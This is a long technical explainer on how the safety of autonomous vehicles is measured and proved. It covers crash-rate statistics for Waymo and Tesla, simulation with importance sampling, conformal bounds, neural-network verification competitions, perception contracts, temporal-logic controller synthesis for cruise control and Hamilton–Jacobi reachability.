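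Critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver. Streetsblog USA's headline calls that bar "way too low", since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare itself with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Insurance claims provide a partial answer. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent cars. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results apply only to those roads.

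### The missing Tesla figures

There is no comparable record for Tesla. Companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, and according to IIHS, Waymo is the only one that volunteers its driverless miles. Outsiders can therefore count the crashes of Tesla's driverless cars but can't calculate a crash rate. Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, instead of how many. In the more severe rear-end crashes, for instance, automated cars were the striking vehicle far less often than human-driven cars were. But a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still have too many of them. Waymo also accounts for at least 79 per cent of the driverless crashes that Jang compared.

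Most Teslas on the road have the supervised system, whose crash rate reflects the human driver as well as the software. A driver who takes over in time keeps a software failure out of the crash statistics, while an inattentive driver can turn a small failure into a crash. To assess the software alone, researchers would need to know how often drivers took over and what would have happened otherwise. They would also need miles by road type and a definition of "crash" that matches the one used in data on human drivers. Without this information, the systems closest to a pure end-to-end policy may be the hardest to assess.

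### What a good average can hide

Suppose a policy kills somebody every time it meets any of eleven situations, each of which arises once in a billion miles. It would cause 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the overall American rate. Over 271 million miles, each situation has a 76 per cent chance of never coming up, but the chance that none of the eleven comes up is only 5 per cent, which is the zero-death bound again. A record with no deaths can therefore put an upper limit on the total danger from situations the car hasn't met, but it can't rule out any particular deadly situation.

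Some failures are discovered on the road. In June 2026, Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo had issued the recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Human drivers make this mistake too, but cars with the same software share the same weaknesses, so a storm or a faulty update could cause many crashes at once. The formulas above assume that crashes are independent, so they can give too much confidence in the safety of a fleet like this.

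When a fleet moves to a new city, much of the safety evidence has to be collected again. In Atlanta, Waymo's first 5.4 million miles included no crash with a serious injury, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30 per cent chance of the same result. Waymo already had significantly fewer airbag and injury crashes there than human drivers would have had, and Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan considers the consistency across cities a reason to trust the conclusions. But the five cities have no appreciable snowfall, and in July 2026 Waymo announced that it was preparing to drive without humans in Denver, which gets plenty of snow. It was also starting to test its system on a different vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5.

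The software also changes. Waymo's record pools every version since driverless service began, partly because splitting it would leave too few miles to analyse. Suppose Waymo installs a new version on the whole fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on these roads, so the new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one, which takes three and a half weeks, to show that it is no worse than people. Waymo's own record is three such crashes in 271 million miles, and the new version would have to drive another 271 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than that. Waymo will probably have replaced it by then. Waymo therefore uses its safety case to decide whether to release a version, and uses the road record afterwards to check that decision.

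### Simulated miles

Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that could supplement road testing. In a simulator, a policy can drive 272 million miles without putting anyone at risk, and engineers can repeat the test for every new version. Waymo has used simulation to study fatal crashes, for which its road data are not yet sufficient. Its researchers reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

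These results suggest that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But the sample contains only situations in which humans crashed, so it leaves out crashes that a human would avoid but the software would not.

A simulated crash rate applies to real roads only if the simulator is accurate in the situations that matter. Let δ be the probability, per mile, that the car crashes fatally on the road in a situation where the simulator shows it driving on safely. The real death rate could exceed the simulated one by as much as δ, so the simulated result is useful only if δ is well below the human rate of about one death per 100 million miles. If engineers treat the simulator as a black box and check it against real driving, the earlier formula applies to δ too, and they need around 300 million real miles just to show that δ is below one in 100 million. They can reduce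 that mileage only by testing the parts separately, such as the tyre model, the simulated cameras and the behaviour of other drivers, and arguing that errors in the parts can't combine into something worse.

### Sampling rare events on purpose

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so engineers use *importance sampling*, which means they test dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic and then correct the crash rate for the difference. Let p(x) be how often situation x arises in real traffic and q(x) how often it appears in the tests. Each crash in situation x counts with weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

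For example, suppose that another car cuts in sharply in one encounter in a million, and that the policy crashes in 1 per cent of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 100 million encounters, so ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce one crash. If engineers instead run 10,000 simulations and include a sharp cut-in in half of them, they will see about 50 crashes. They weight each crash by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, which is one in a million divided by one half, or two in a million. Adding the 50 weights and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the true rate of one in 100 million, using a ten-thousandth of the runs that ordinary simulation would need to produce one crash.

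The method depends on knowing p(x). If sharp cut-ins are twice as common as the engineers believe, the true crash rate is twice their estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The test must also include every kind of situation in which the policy crashes. If no one thought to simulate a wall across the road, like the one the best systems in Fail2Drive failed to handle, the estimate will leave out those crashes.

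### Conformal bounds

*Conformal prediction* doesn't require a model of traffic. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. Engineers collect 999 recorded cases that the network didn't train on, measure how far off each prediction was, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 1.8 metres, the probability that the next prediction will be off by more than 1.8 metres is at most 1 per cent. A planner can then keep the car an extra 1.8 metres away from the predicted position.

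If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only ten of those places lie above the 990th-smallest old error. This works for any network, but one that predicts badly will need a very wide margin.

Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. Distribution shift violates it, and the planner can too. If the car starts keeping further away from pedestrians, they may step out more readily, and the old errors would then no longer represent the new ones. Corrected versions of the method exist, but using them requires knowing how the distribution has changed.

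Even when the assumption holds, the 1 per cent is an average over all cases. The margin could fail for one pedestrian in five at night if it almost never failed by day. The 1 per cent also applies to a single prediction, and a trip contains thousands. Engineers can instead rank whole trips by their worst error, which gives a guarantee per trip, but guaranteeing a failure probability of one in a million takes at least 999,999 recorded trips. For probabilities as low as those of fatal crashes, engineers would again need about as much data as in the mileage calculation.

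## Can a driving network be proved safe after training?

Road tests and simulations check a network on only a sample of inputs. But a trained network is a fixed formula, built from additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so a computer can analyze it without trying inputs one by one. To verify a network f, engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, then use a program called a verifier to try to prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, no answer.

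### Verifying two neurons

Most of the networks that verifiers handle use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a network with two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose y must never exceed 3. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity separately. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit. The two neurons can't both output 2, because the first does so only when x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the second outputs 0.

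An exact method splits each neuron into two cases, depending on whether its input is positive. If both inputs are positive, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y is either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y = 0. So y never exceeds 2, and the limit of 3 holds. The network is linear within each case, so its maximum there is easy to find, but every extra neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

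Clever algorithms can skip most of these cases, but probably not for every network. As Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, verification is NP-complete, which means no one knows a method that is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Katz and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks in 2017. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) can encode the condition "a or b or not c", since it equals 1 when the condition is false and 0 when it is true. Other neurons can check that every input really is 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input satisfies all the conditions could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

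NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, and many useful questions are easier. The most successful verifiers use *bound propagation* with branching. Instead of a separate range for each neuron, they keep a straight-line bound that still depends on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the line z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

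This proves the limit of 3 without any splitting, because x₂ cancels out. To prove a limit of 2.5, the verifier has to split the first neuron. If that neuron's input is negative, the same method gives a bound of 2. If it is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits the second neuron as well and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. It examines three cases in total instead of four. In a large network it can skip a huge number of cases, because a neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout X never needs splitting.

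### How large a network can verifiers handle?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports this year's results from an annual competition between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The winner had more mixed results on some of the other benchmarks.

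| What the networks do | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify images (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify images (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

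Verifiers have improved a great deal. When researchers first studied the aircraft networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems, each in under two minutes. But the percentages don't measure how often a verifier can answer a typical question, because the people who set the image problems often removed the easy ones.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons nearly unaffected. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner failed on 77 of 200 problems in which every pixel could change by 1/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. Transformers are the usual architecture for vision-language-action drivers, which can have billions of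 parameters. A driver with seven billion would be about 50 times the size of VGG16 and 100,000 times the size of the competition's transformers.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one otherwise strong tool did so 94 times. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no such errors. Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to catch. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a mistake. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate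 program can check. They also point out that many verifiers use calculations that assume exact real numbers, while computers round, so results very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

### From one decision to a whole drive

A proof of this kind usually covers only a single decision. Proving that a car stays safe in closed loop takes a longer calculation.

Engineers usually check a trained driving network with reachability analysis, which starts from a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. The verifier bounds what the network could do anywhere in that set, then uses the equations of motion to bound where the car could be at the next step. It repeats this for as many steps as the proof covers and checks that none of the resulting sets includes a collision. Each set must contain every state the car could reach, but it normally contains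 some impossible ones too, and the next step starts from those as well.

For example, suppose a car is up to one metre left or right of the lane centre, and at every step its controller moves it back by half its distance from the centre. After ten steps it is within a millimetre of the centre. Now suppose we track the ranges of its position p and the correction u separately. If p is between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5, so we calculate that p + u is between −1.5 and 1.5. This calculation ignores the fact that u always points back towards the centre. The calculated range therefore grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it includes positions 58 metres from the centre.

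Good tools track how p and u are related and do far better than this, but the problem remains. In the 2026 ARCH competition for closed-loop verification, four tools attempted 12 problems. Sasaki and colleagues report that the controllers had at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. In one problem, a network balances a pole on a moving cart, making 500 decisions in ten seconds. Only one tool proved that the network works, and only after cutting the range of starting states to 40 per cent in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3 per cent of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the many control steps make this problem hard. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but one tool's computed set "explodes over time", and nobody solved the full problem. Apart from some faster running times, the results were essentially the same as in 2025.

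The competition's driving problem is adaptive cruise control. A network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the distance to the car ahead and both cars' speeds, and chooses an acceleration ten times a second. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and brakes. All four tools took about three seconds or less to prove that the gap stays above ten metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, although one treated the network as acting continuously. The proof covers five seconds of one braking manoeuvre, and each car's starting speed can vary by only 0.2 metres per second. A twenty-minute trip at the same control rate would involve 12,000 decisions and many different manoeuvres.

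Engineers can avoid this accumulation if they have a safe set, because proving that the network's next action always keeps the car in the set covers every later step too. One VNN-COMP benchmark takes this approach for control tasks with two to six state variables, using networks to define the safe sets. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six of the candidate sets valid and finding counterexamples to the rest. However, somebody has to find a candidate set before a verifier can check it, and finding one becomes difficult when the state includes several other road users. The highway study in KeYmaera X also covers trips of any length, but it uses a theorem about two cars instead of computing sets step by step.

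### Which pixels show a pedestrian?

The cruise-control network receives the distance to the car ahead as a number, but an end-to-end policy receives images. Engineers would want to prove something like "whenever a pedestrian is less than 20 metres ahead, the car brakes". The proof would need a definition of the set of images that show a pedestrian that close, and nobody can write one. It would have to cover people in raincoats, people half hidden behind vans and people pushing bicycles, in every kind of light. A formula that picked out exactly those images would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

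In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) noted that proofs about vehicles generally assume the positions of relevant objects are known, at least within some margin, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. They added that it is hard even to define what it means for a vision system to be correct in general.

Most verification of image networks avoids the question by starting from a recorded image and allowing each pixel to change slightly. A proof then shows that the network's output stays the same for all those near-copies. It doesn't show that the original output was right, and it doesn't cover images of a different pedestrian. Allowing larger changes doesn't help much, because if every pixel can vary enough to turn day into night, the allowed images include vast numbers that no camera could produce, and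 the network may well fail on some of them.

### Between clear weather and fog

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) uses a much narrower set. In the CARLA simulator, the researchers captured pairs of images from exactly the same position, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then considered every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

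Only s varies, so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands of pixel values. The four networks tested this way had 5,152 to 101,888 neurons and steered a car at a constant 20 miles per hour, two on a highway loop and two on an arterial road. In each pair, one network had trained only in clear weather and the other in all four conditions.

To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they started from the lane. It is 3.5 metres wide and the car about 2.16, which leaves 0.67 metres on either side. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L and a constant steering error Δ gradually turns away from the lane's direction, and after T seconds it has moved sideways by

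v²T²Δ / 2L

They set T to 1.85 seconds, based on when cars began to leave the lane on the highway. This gives a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees. Bound propagation then gave an upper limit on how far each condition could shift the network's steering, averaged over the whole route. On the arterial road, the calculation covered 133 positions, each with its own value of s, and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

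The verifier's verdicts matched simulated driving in 10 of the 12 combinations of network, road and condition, excluding clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition. The verifier approved five combinations, and the car stayed in its lane in all five. The car also stayed in its lane in the two mismatches, but the verifier did not approve them because some pattern of fog or darkness, varying from one position to the next, would push the average steering error past the limit. Real fog varies along a road, but hardly ever in the worst possible pattern.

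Ghalan and colleagues highlight two failures on the arterial road. In fog, the network trained in clear weather had an average deviation of 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength, but 1.01 times at s = 0.41. In low sun, its average deviation was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. The network would have passed in both conditions if it had been tested only at full strength, although the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures occurred between the test cases.

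That conclusion doesn't follow, because the car made those laps in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated deviation was within tolerance. Whatever happens at intermediate strengths, the criterion missed a real failure at full strength. Averaging may be the cause, since steering too far left on one bend can cancel steering too far right on another. The images also come from fixed positions along the route, so the calculation doesn't cover what the car would see after drifting elsewhere. Even among the approved combinations, one car drifted 0.67 metres from the lane centre, its entire margin. The bounds are mathematically sound, but using average steering to judge whether the car will stay in its lane is an approximation.

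### Replacing the camera with a generator

Another way around the pixel problem is to train a generative network that produces the image the camera would capture in any given state. Engineers join this generator to the driving network and verify the two as a single network. Its inputs are then quantities such as distance and speed, so sets of inputs are easy to define, and the verifier can track the car's state from one step to the next.

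Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested this on emergency braking in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Their image generator takes the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. Earlier generators created variety from random numbers with no physical meaning, so a range of those numbers didn't correspond to any particular range of conditions. The new generator reproduced unseen simulator images more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters, and a smaller generator is easier to verify.

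They divided the starting states into cells and searched each for a simulated failure. If they found none, they tried to prove the cell safe by calculating forwards from the start and, where that was too imprecise, backwards from the collision. On a greyscale version of the task with an older generator, an earlier verifier had left 38 per cent of the state space unresolved, and the new procedure resolved all of it. With colour images and the new generator, it resolved over 80 per cent. Resolved cells include those where the car fails, so these figures are not the proportion of safe states.

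The proof applies to the real car only to the extent that the generator's images match the real camera's. If the generator never produces a pedestrian in an unusual costume, the proof doesn't cover that case. The generated images must also affect the controller the way real ones do, as well as look similar. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard mathematical model of fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well. They had to abandon it because the steering network reacted far more strongly to the artificial fog than to the simulator's. Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on images alone, without considering how the controller would respond to them. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) addresses this problem by including the controller's response in the generator's training. But its generator produces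 only one image for each state, so it can't represent changes in weather or light.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can also split the proof between perception and control. A *perception contract* limits the vision network's error, for instance by requiring that it never overestimate the distance to a pedestrian by more than two metres. The rest of the proof uses the contract instead of images.

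Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a stationary pedestrian. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. It gets a new distance estimate every tenth of a second, or every metre, and brakes as soon as an estimate is 13 metres or less. If estimates are never more than 2 metres too high, an estimate above 13 metres means the true distance is above 11, so it will still be above 10 when the next estimate arrives. We can therefore prove, without analysing pixels, that the car will always stop in time if it starts far enough away and its brakes respond at once.

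Engineers still have to show that the vision network satisfies the contract. Akinwande and colleagues argue that formal models of perception, including those of Hsieh and colleagues (2022), either fail to capture the variation in real images or become too complex to verify in closed loop. Without a definition of which images show a pedestrian, engineers have to check the contract on labelled examples. This supports a statistical claim, such as a conformal bound on the distance error, which again requires huge samples when failures must be very rare. The contract also has to cover missed detections, because a network that doesn't detect the pedestrian outputs no distance.

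## How is a controller synthesised from a specification?

Controller synthesis computes a controller instead of checking a finished one. It usually treats driving as a game between the car and its surroundings. Engineers model how both can move, write the requirements as a formula, and divide the model's states into a finite number of cells. A program then searches for a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the surroundings do, and translates that strategy into braking, acceleration or steering.

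Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016), in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, did all of this for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and keeps its distance when there is a car ahead. Their model treats the car as a 1,370-kilogram mass moving along a straight line. The controller chooses the combined force of engine and brakes, up to 0.2 times the car's weight forwards or 0.3 times backwards. These limits keep the ride comfortable. When there is a car ahead, the model tracks the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. The car ahead may move in any way that keeps its speed between 0 and 20 metres per second and its acceleration between −0.97 and 0.65 metres per second squared.

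### Writing the requirements as a formula

Nilsson and colleagues wrote their specification in linear temporal logic, a language whose formulas are true or false of an infinite sequence of states. Its basic statements, such as "the car is moving", are true or false in a single state, and temporal operators turn them into statements about the sequence.

| Formula | When it is true | Driving example |
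|---|---|---|
| G p (always p) | p holds at every step | The car never touches anything |
| F p (eventually p) | p holds at some step | The car reaches its destination |
| p U q (p until q) | q holds at some step, and p at every step before it | The car stays below 25 mph until it reaches the sign that ends the work zone |
| G F p | p keeps holding again, forever | A shuttle bus keeps returning to the station |
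| F G p | From some step on, p always holds | The car settles at its set speed |

A small detail in a formula can make it impossible to satisfy. The pedestrian rule from the review by Mehdipour and colleagues, G(por → (sd U pos)), requires the car to slow down, but its "until" also requires the pedestrian to reach the sidewalk eventually. A pedestrian who stays in the road forever breaks the rule however well the car drives, so a synthesis program would report that no controller can satisfy it.

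Engineers can fix this by adding an assumption, so that the car has to obey the rule only if pedestrians always leave the road eventually. *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (Mattila, Mo and Murray, 2015) uses formulas of this general type, which require the car to keep achieving its goals if its surroundings keep meeting certain conditions. However, an "if" statement is also true when its assumption is false, so a controller can satisfy the formula by blocking the kerb and trapping a pedestrian in the road, if the model allows it.

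Nilsson and colleagues took their requirements from the international standard for adaptive cruise control. They measure the distance to the car ahead as a time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. When the gap is too short for the set speed, the controller is in "time gap mode", and two of the requirements are

G(time gap mode → headway ≥ 1 s)

G(G time gap mode → F G headway ≥ 1.4 s)

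In this mode, the headway must never fall below one second, and if the car stays in the mode forever, the headway must eventually settle at 1.4 seconds or more. Another formula requires the force to stay within the comfort limits. If the car keeps switching between modes, it never has to reach its target, because the standard doesn't specify what should happen then.

The standard also requires the car to "maintain" a set speed, here 25 metres per second. Nilsson and colleagues point out that this could mean either not exceeding the speed or staying close to it. Under the first reading, a parked car satisfies the whole specification. They synthesised controllers for both readings.

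### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a car is some number of cells away from a parked obstacle and has a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it changes its speed by at most one, then moves forward at its new speed. It crashes if the gap to the obstacle becomes negative. We write a state as (gap, speed), so a car in state (3, 2) that holds its speed moves to (1, 2).

The program starts with every state in which the car hasn't crashed. It then removes any state where every available action leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

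The first pass removes (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3). In state (1, 3), for example, the hardest braking reduces the speed to 2, so the car moves two cells, but the gap is only one. The second pass removes (2, 3), because braking from there leads to (0, 2), where the car has not yet collided but can no longer avoid it. The third pass removes nothing, because a car in (3, 3) can brake to (1, 2), then (0, 1), then (0, 0). The smallest safe gaps at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0, 0, 1 and 3.

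The remaining states form a safe set, which defines the controller. The controller may take any action that keeps the car in the set. In (3, 2) the car may slow down or hold its speed but not accelerate, since that would take it to (0, 3). Every state in the set has at least one permitted action, so the car can keep driving forever without crashing. From any removed state, a crash is unavoidable within two steps.

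Mathematicians call this a *fixed-point computation*, because it stops at a set that another pass leaves unchanged. Let W₀ be the set of all states without a crash, and let Pre(W) be the set of states from which the car can make sure that its next state is in W. Each pass computes

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∩ Pre(Wₖ)

With finitely many states, the computation always finishes. For a requirement with "eventually", the computation works in the opposite direction, starting with the goal states and repeatedly adding states from which the car can force its way into the set. The cruise-control formula combines "always" and "eventually", so solving it requires nesting several of these computations.

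### When the obstacle can drive

Now replace the parked obstacle with a car that also has a speed from 0 to 3 and can change it by at most one per step. The state needs a third number for that car's speed. At each step, the gap grows by the other car's new speed and shrinks by our car's new speed. Our car has to choose its action without knowing what the other driver is about to do, so Pre(W) becomes

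Pre(W) = {states where *some* action of our car leads into W for *every* move of the other car}

Suppose our car is going at speed 3, one cell behind a car going at speed 2. If our car brakes to 2 and the other car holds its speed, the gap stays at 1, which is safe. But if the other car brakes to 1, the gap falls to 0 while our car is still going at 2. The other car can then stop, and even with the hardest braking our car moves forward one cell and hits it. The program removes the state because the other car could brake in this way.

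Repeating the computation for all combinations gives these smallest safe gaps:

| Our speed | Other car parked or at speed 1 | Other car at speed 2 | Other car at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on which moves the model allows. If we assume that the other car always holds its speed, our car can follow at speed 3 behind a car at speed 2 with a gap of 0 instead of 2. The gaps of 0 at equal speeds also depend on the two cars braking equally well. If the other car could slow down by two per step, our car would need a gap of 2 when both were at speed 3.

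### From cells back to a car

Real speeds and gaps vary continuously, so engineers need an abstraction before they can play this game. Nilsson and colleagues placed grid points at every half metre of gap and every half metre per second of each car's speed, about 1.2 million points in all. For each point and each available force, the program PESSOA computed where the cars could be half a second later.

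A single action usually has several possible results. If the car ahead is going at 18 metres per second, its permitted braking and acceleration mean it could be going at anywhere from about 17.5 to 18.3 half a second later. On the grid, its next speed could be 17.5, 18 or 18.5, and a safe action has to work for all three. The program also allows for rounding errors by slightly shrinking every safe region and target region before it solves the game. On the road, the controller measures the speeds and the gap, finds a nearby grid point and looks up which forces are safe there.

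The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) states the resulting theorem in general form: every sequence of states that the model Σ can produce under the controller C satisfies the specification φ. If the model gives probabilities for the surroundings' moves, the theorem may instead be that φ holds with probability at least 1 − ε.

The synthesis algorithm may also report that no controller exists. In the hand-solved game, this result is correct for every removed state. With an abstraction, it may be wrong, because a finer grid might reveal a controller that a coarse one missed.

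Mattila and colleagues deal with this by building two abstractions. The pessimistic one includes a move from one cell to another only if the car can make that move from every point in the first cell, while the optimistic one includes it if the car can make it from at least one point. If the car can win the pessimistic game from some cell, a correct controller exists for every state in that cell. If it can't win even the optimistic game, no correct controller exists for any state in the cell. The program splits the remaining cells and tries again.

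For example, if a car needs 10 metres to stop, a cell that covers gaps from 8 to 12 metres is a "maybe" cell, because the car can stop in time from only some of them. If the cell is split at 10 metres, the car can stop in time from any gap in the upper half, but no controller can stop it in time from the lower half.

Impossible situations also arise in cruise control. If a slow car cuts in just ahead of a fast one, no controller can prevent a collision. Nilsson and colleagues therefore compute a set of starting states along with the controller, and their theorem assumes that other cars cut in only when this leaves the controlled car inside that set. They see the set's boundary as a practical guide to when cruise control should hand over to emergency braking.

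### How the cruise controllers performed

Nilsson and colleagues synthesised one controller with the grid, and building the abstraction took about 70 hours of computing. They synthesised another by applying the removal process directly to continuous regions with flat sides. This method avoids the grid, but it requires a linear approximation of the car's motion and isn't guaranteed to finish on every problem.

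The researchers tested both controllers in CarSim, an industry simulator that models a car with more than 30 continuous variables rather than its speed alone. In the simulation, a slow car left the lane after 3 seconds, and 10 seconds later another cut in 30 metres ahead and began to brake. Both controllers met every requirement. The researchers also ran them on radio-controlled cars, where the controllers updated 100 times a second.

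Even within the model, the theorem covers the car's state only once every half second, so the headway could briefly fall below one second in between, although Nilsson and colleagues say that slightly smaller safe regions would prevent this. The assumption about the other driver matters more. The braking limit of 0.97 metres per second squared is only about a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity. When Nilsson and colleagues allowed up to 3 metres per second squared and a higher top speed, the set of safe starting states became noticeably smaller, and braking in an emergency can be much harder than that.

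*Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a method that looks for the largest disturbance a controller can tolerate, instead of fixing that limit beforehand. In its cruise-control example, the car had to reach one small range of positions and speeds after three steps and another after four. The best linear controller tolerated disturbances of up to 0.03 in the model's units, and a polynomial one tolerated up to 0.045. Both figures come from 100 sampled scenarios, which is weaker evidence than a calculation covering every disturbance.

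Cruise control only controls speed. A 2016 paper, *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, added steering and used control barrier functions, a way of keeping a system inside a safe set, to prove that the two functions are safe when they run together. The paper also tested the controller in CarSim.

### Planning one second at a time

For city driving, *A Control Architecture for Provably-Correct Autonomous Driving* (Aasi, Vasile and Belta, 2021) uses signal temporal logic, which adds numerical quantities and time limits to the operators above. The controller plans as it drives rather than solving a game in advance. Ten times a second, it uses a simple model of the car to plan the next second of driving, choosing the plan that best follows a given route while obeying the active traffic rules. It then simulates the plan with a detailed four-wheel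 model. If the plan breaks a rule, the controller tries similar actions at random, and if none of them works, it brakes fully. Aasi and colleagues tested it in four city scenarios in the CARLA simulator.

This is fast enough for slow city driving, but the guarantee is much weaker than the one for cruise control. The planner assumes that other vehicles will hold their speed and direction, so it covers only one possible future. A short plan can also lead to a state where a crash is unavoidable. In the hand-solved game, a planner that looked only one step ahead would accept (2, 3), because the crash is still two steps away. Aasi and colleagues choose full braking as the most sensible last resort in a city, but they don't prove that it avoids a collision.

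The planner's distance check also contains a mistake that can let cars get too close. To keep the calculation simple, the planner treats cars as points and requires the distances along the two axes to add up to at least one metre. Two points half a metre apart along each axis pass this test, although they are only 0.71 metres apart. Aasi and colleagues argue that the test guarantees enough separation because the sum is never less than the straight-line distance, but this means the straight-line distance can be too short even when the sum is large enough. The detailed simulation checks the cars' full outlines and may catch such errors.

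### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The removal process labels each state safe or unsafe. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, the continuous counterpart of the game, instead uses a value function V to assign each state a number, the smallest safety margin the car will ever have if it acts as well as possible from that state on. A state is safe if V is zero or more.

The hand-solved game shows how this works. Let the margin ℓ be the gap to the parked obstacle. V then satisfies an equation that *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives for systems that move in steps:

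V(state) = min{ℓ(state), max over actions of V(next state)}

To solve it, we start with V = ℓ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. For a car at speed 3, V is the gap minus 2 after one pass and the gap minus 3 after two, then stops changing. After each pass, V is negative in exactly the states that the removal process had removed by then. V also measures how much room is left. In state (5, 3), V is 2, so a car that brakes at once will stop two cells short of the obstacle.

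For a continuous car with gap x, speed v and maximum braking b, the value is the gap minus the stopping distance:

V = x − v²/2b

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a gap of 14 metres, V is 4 metres. If the car's acceleration is u, the gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so V changes at rate −v − uv/b. The best action is full braking, u = −b, which makes this rate zero. Any weaker braking reduces the margin.

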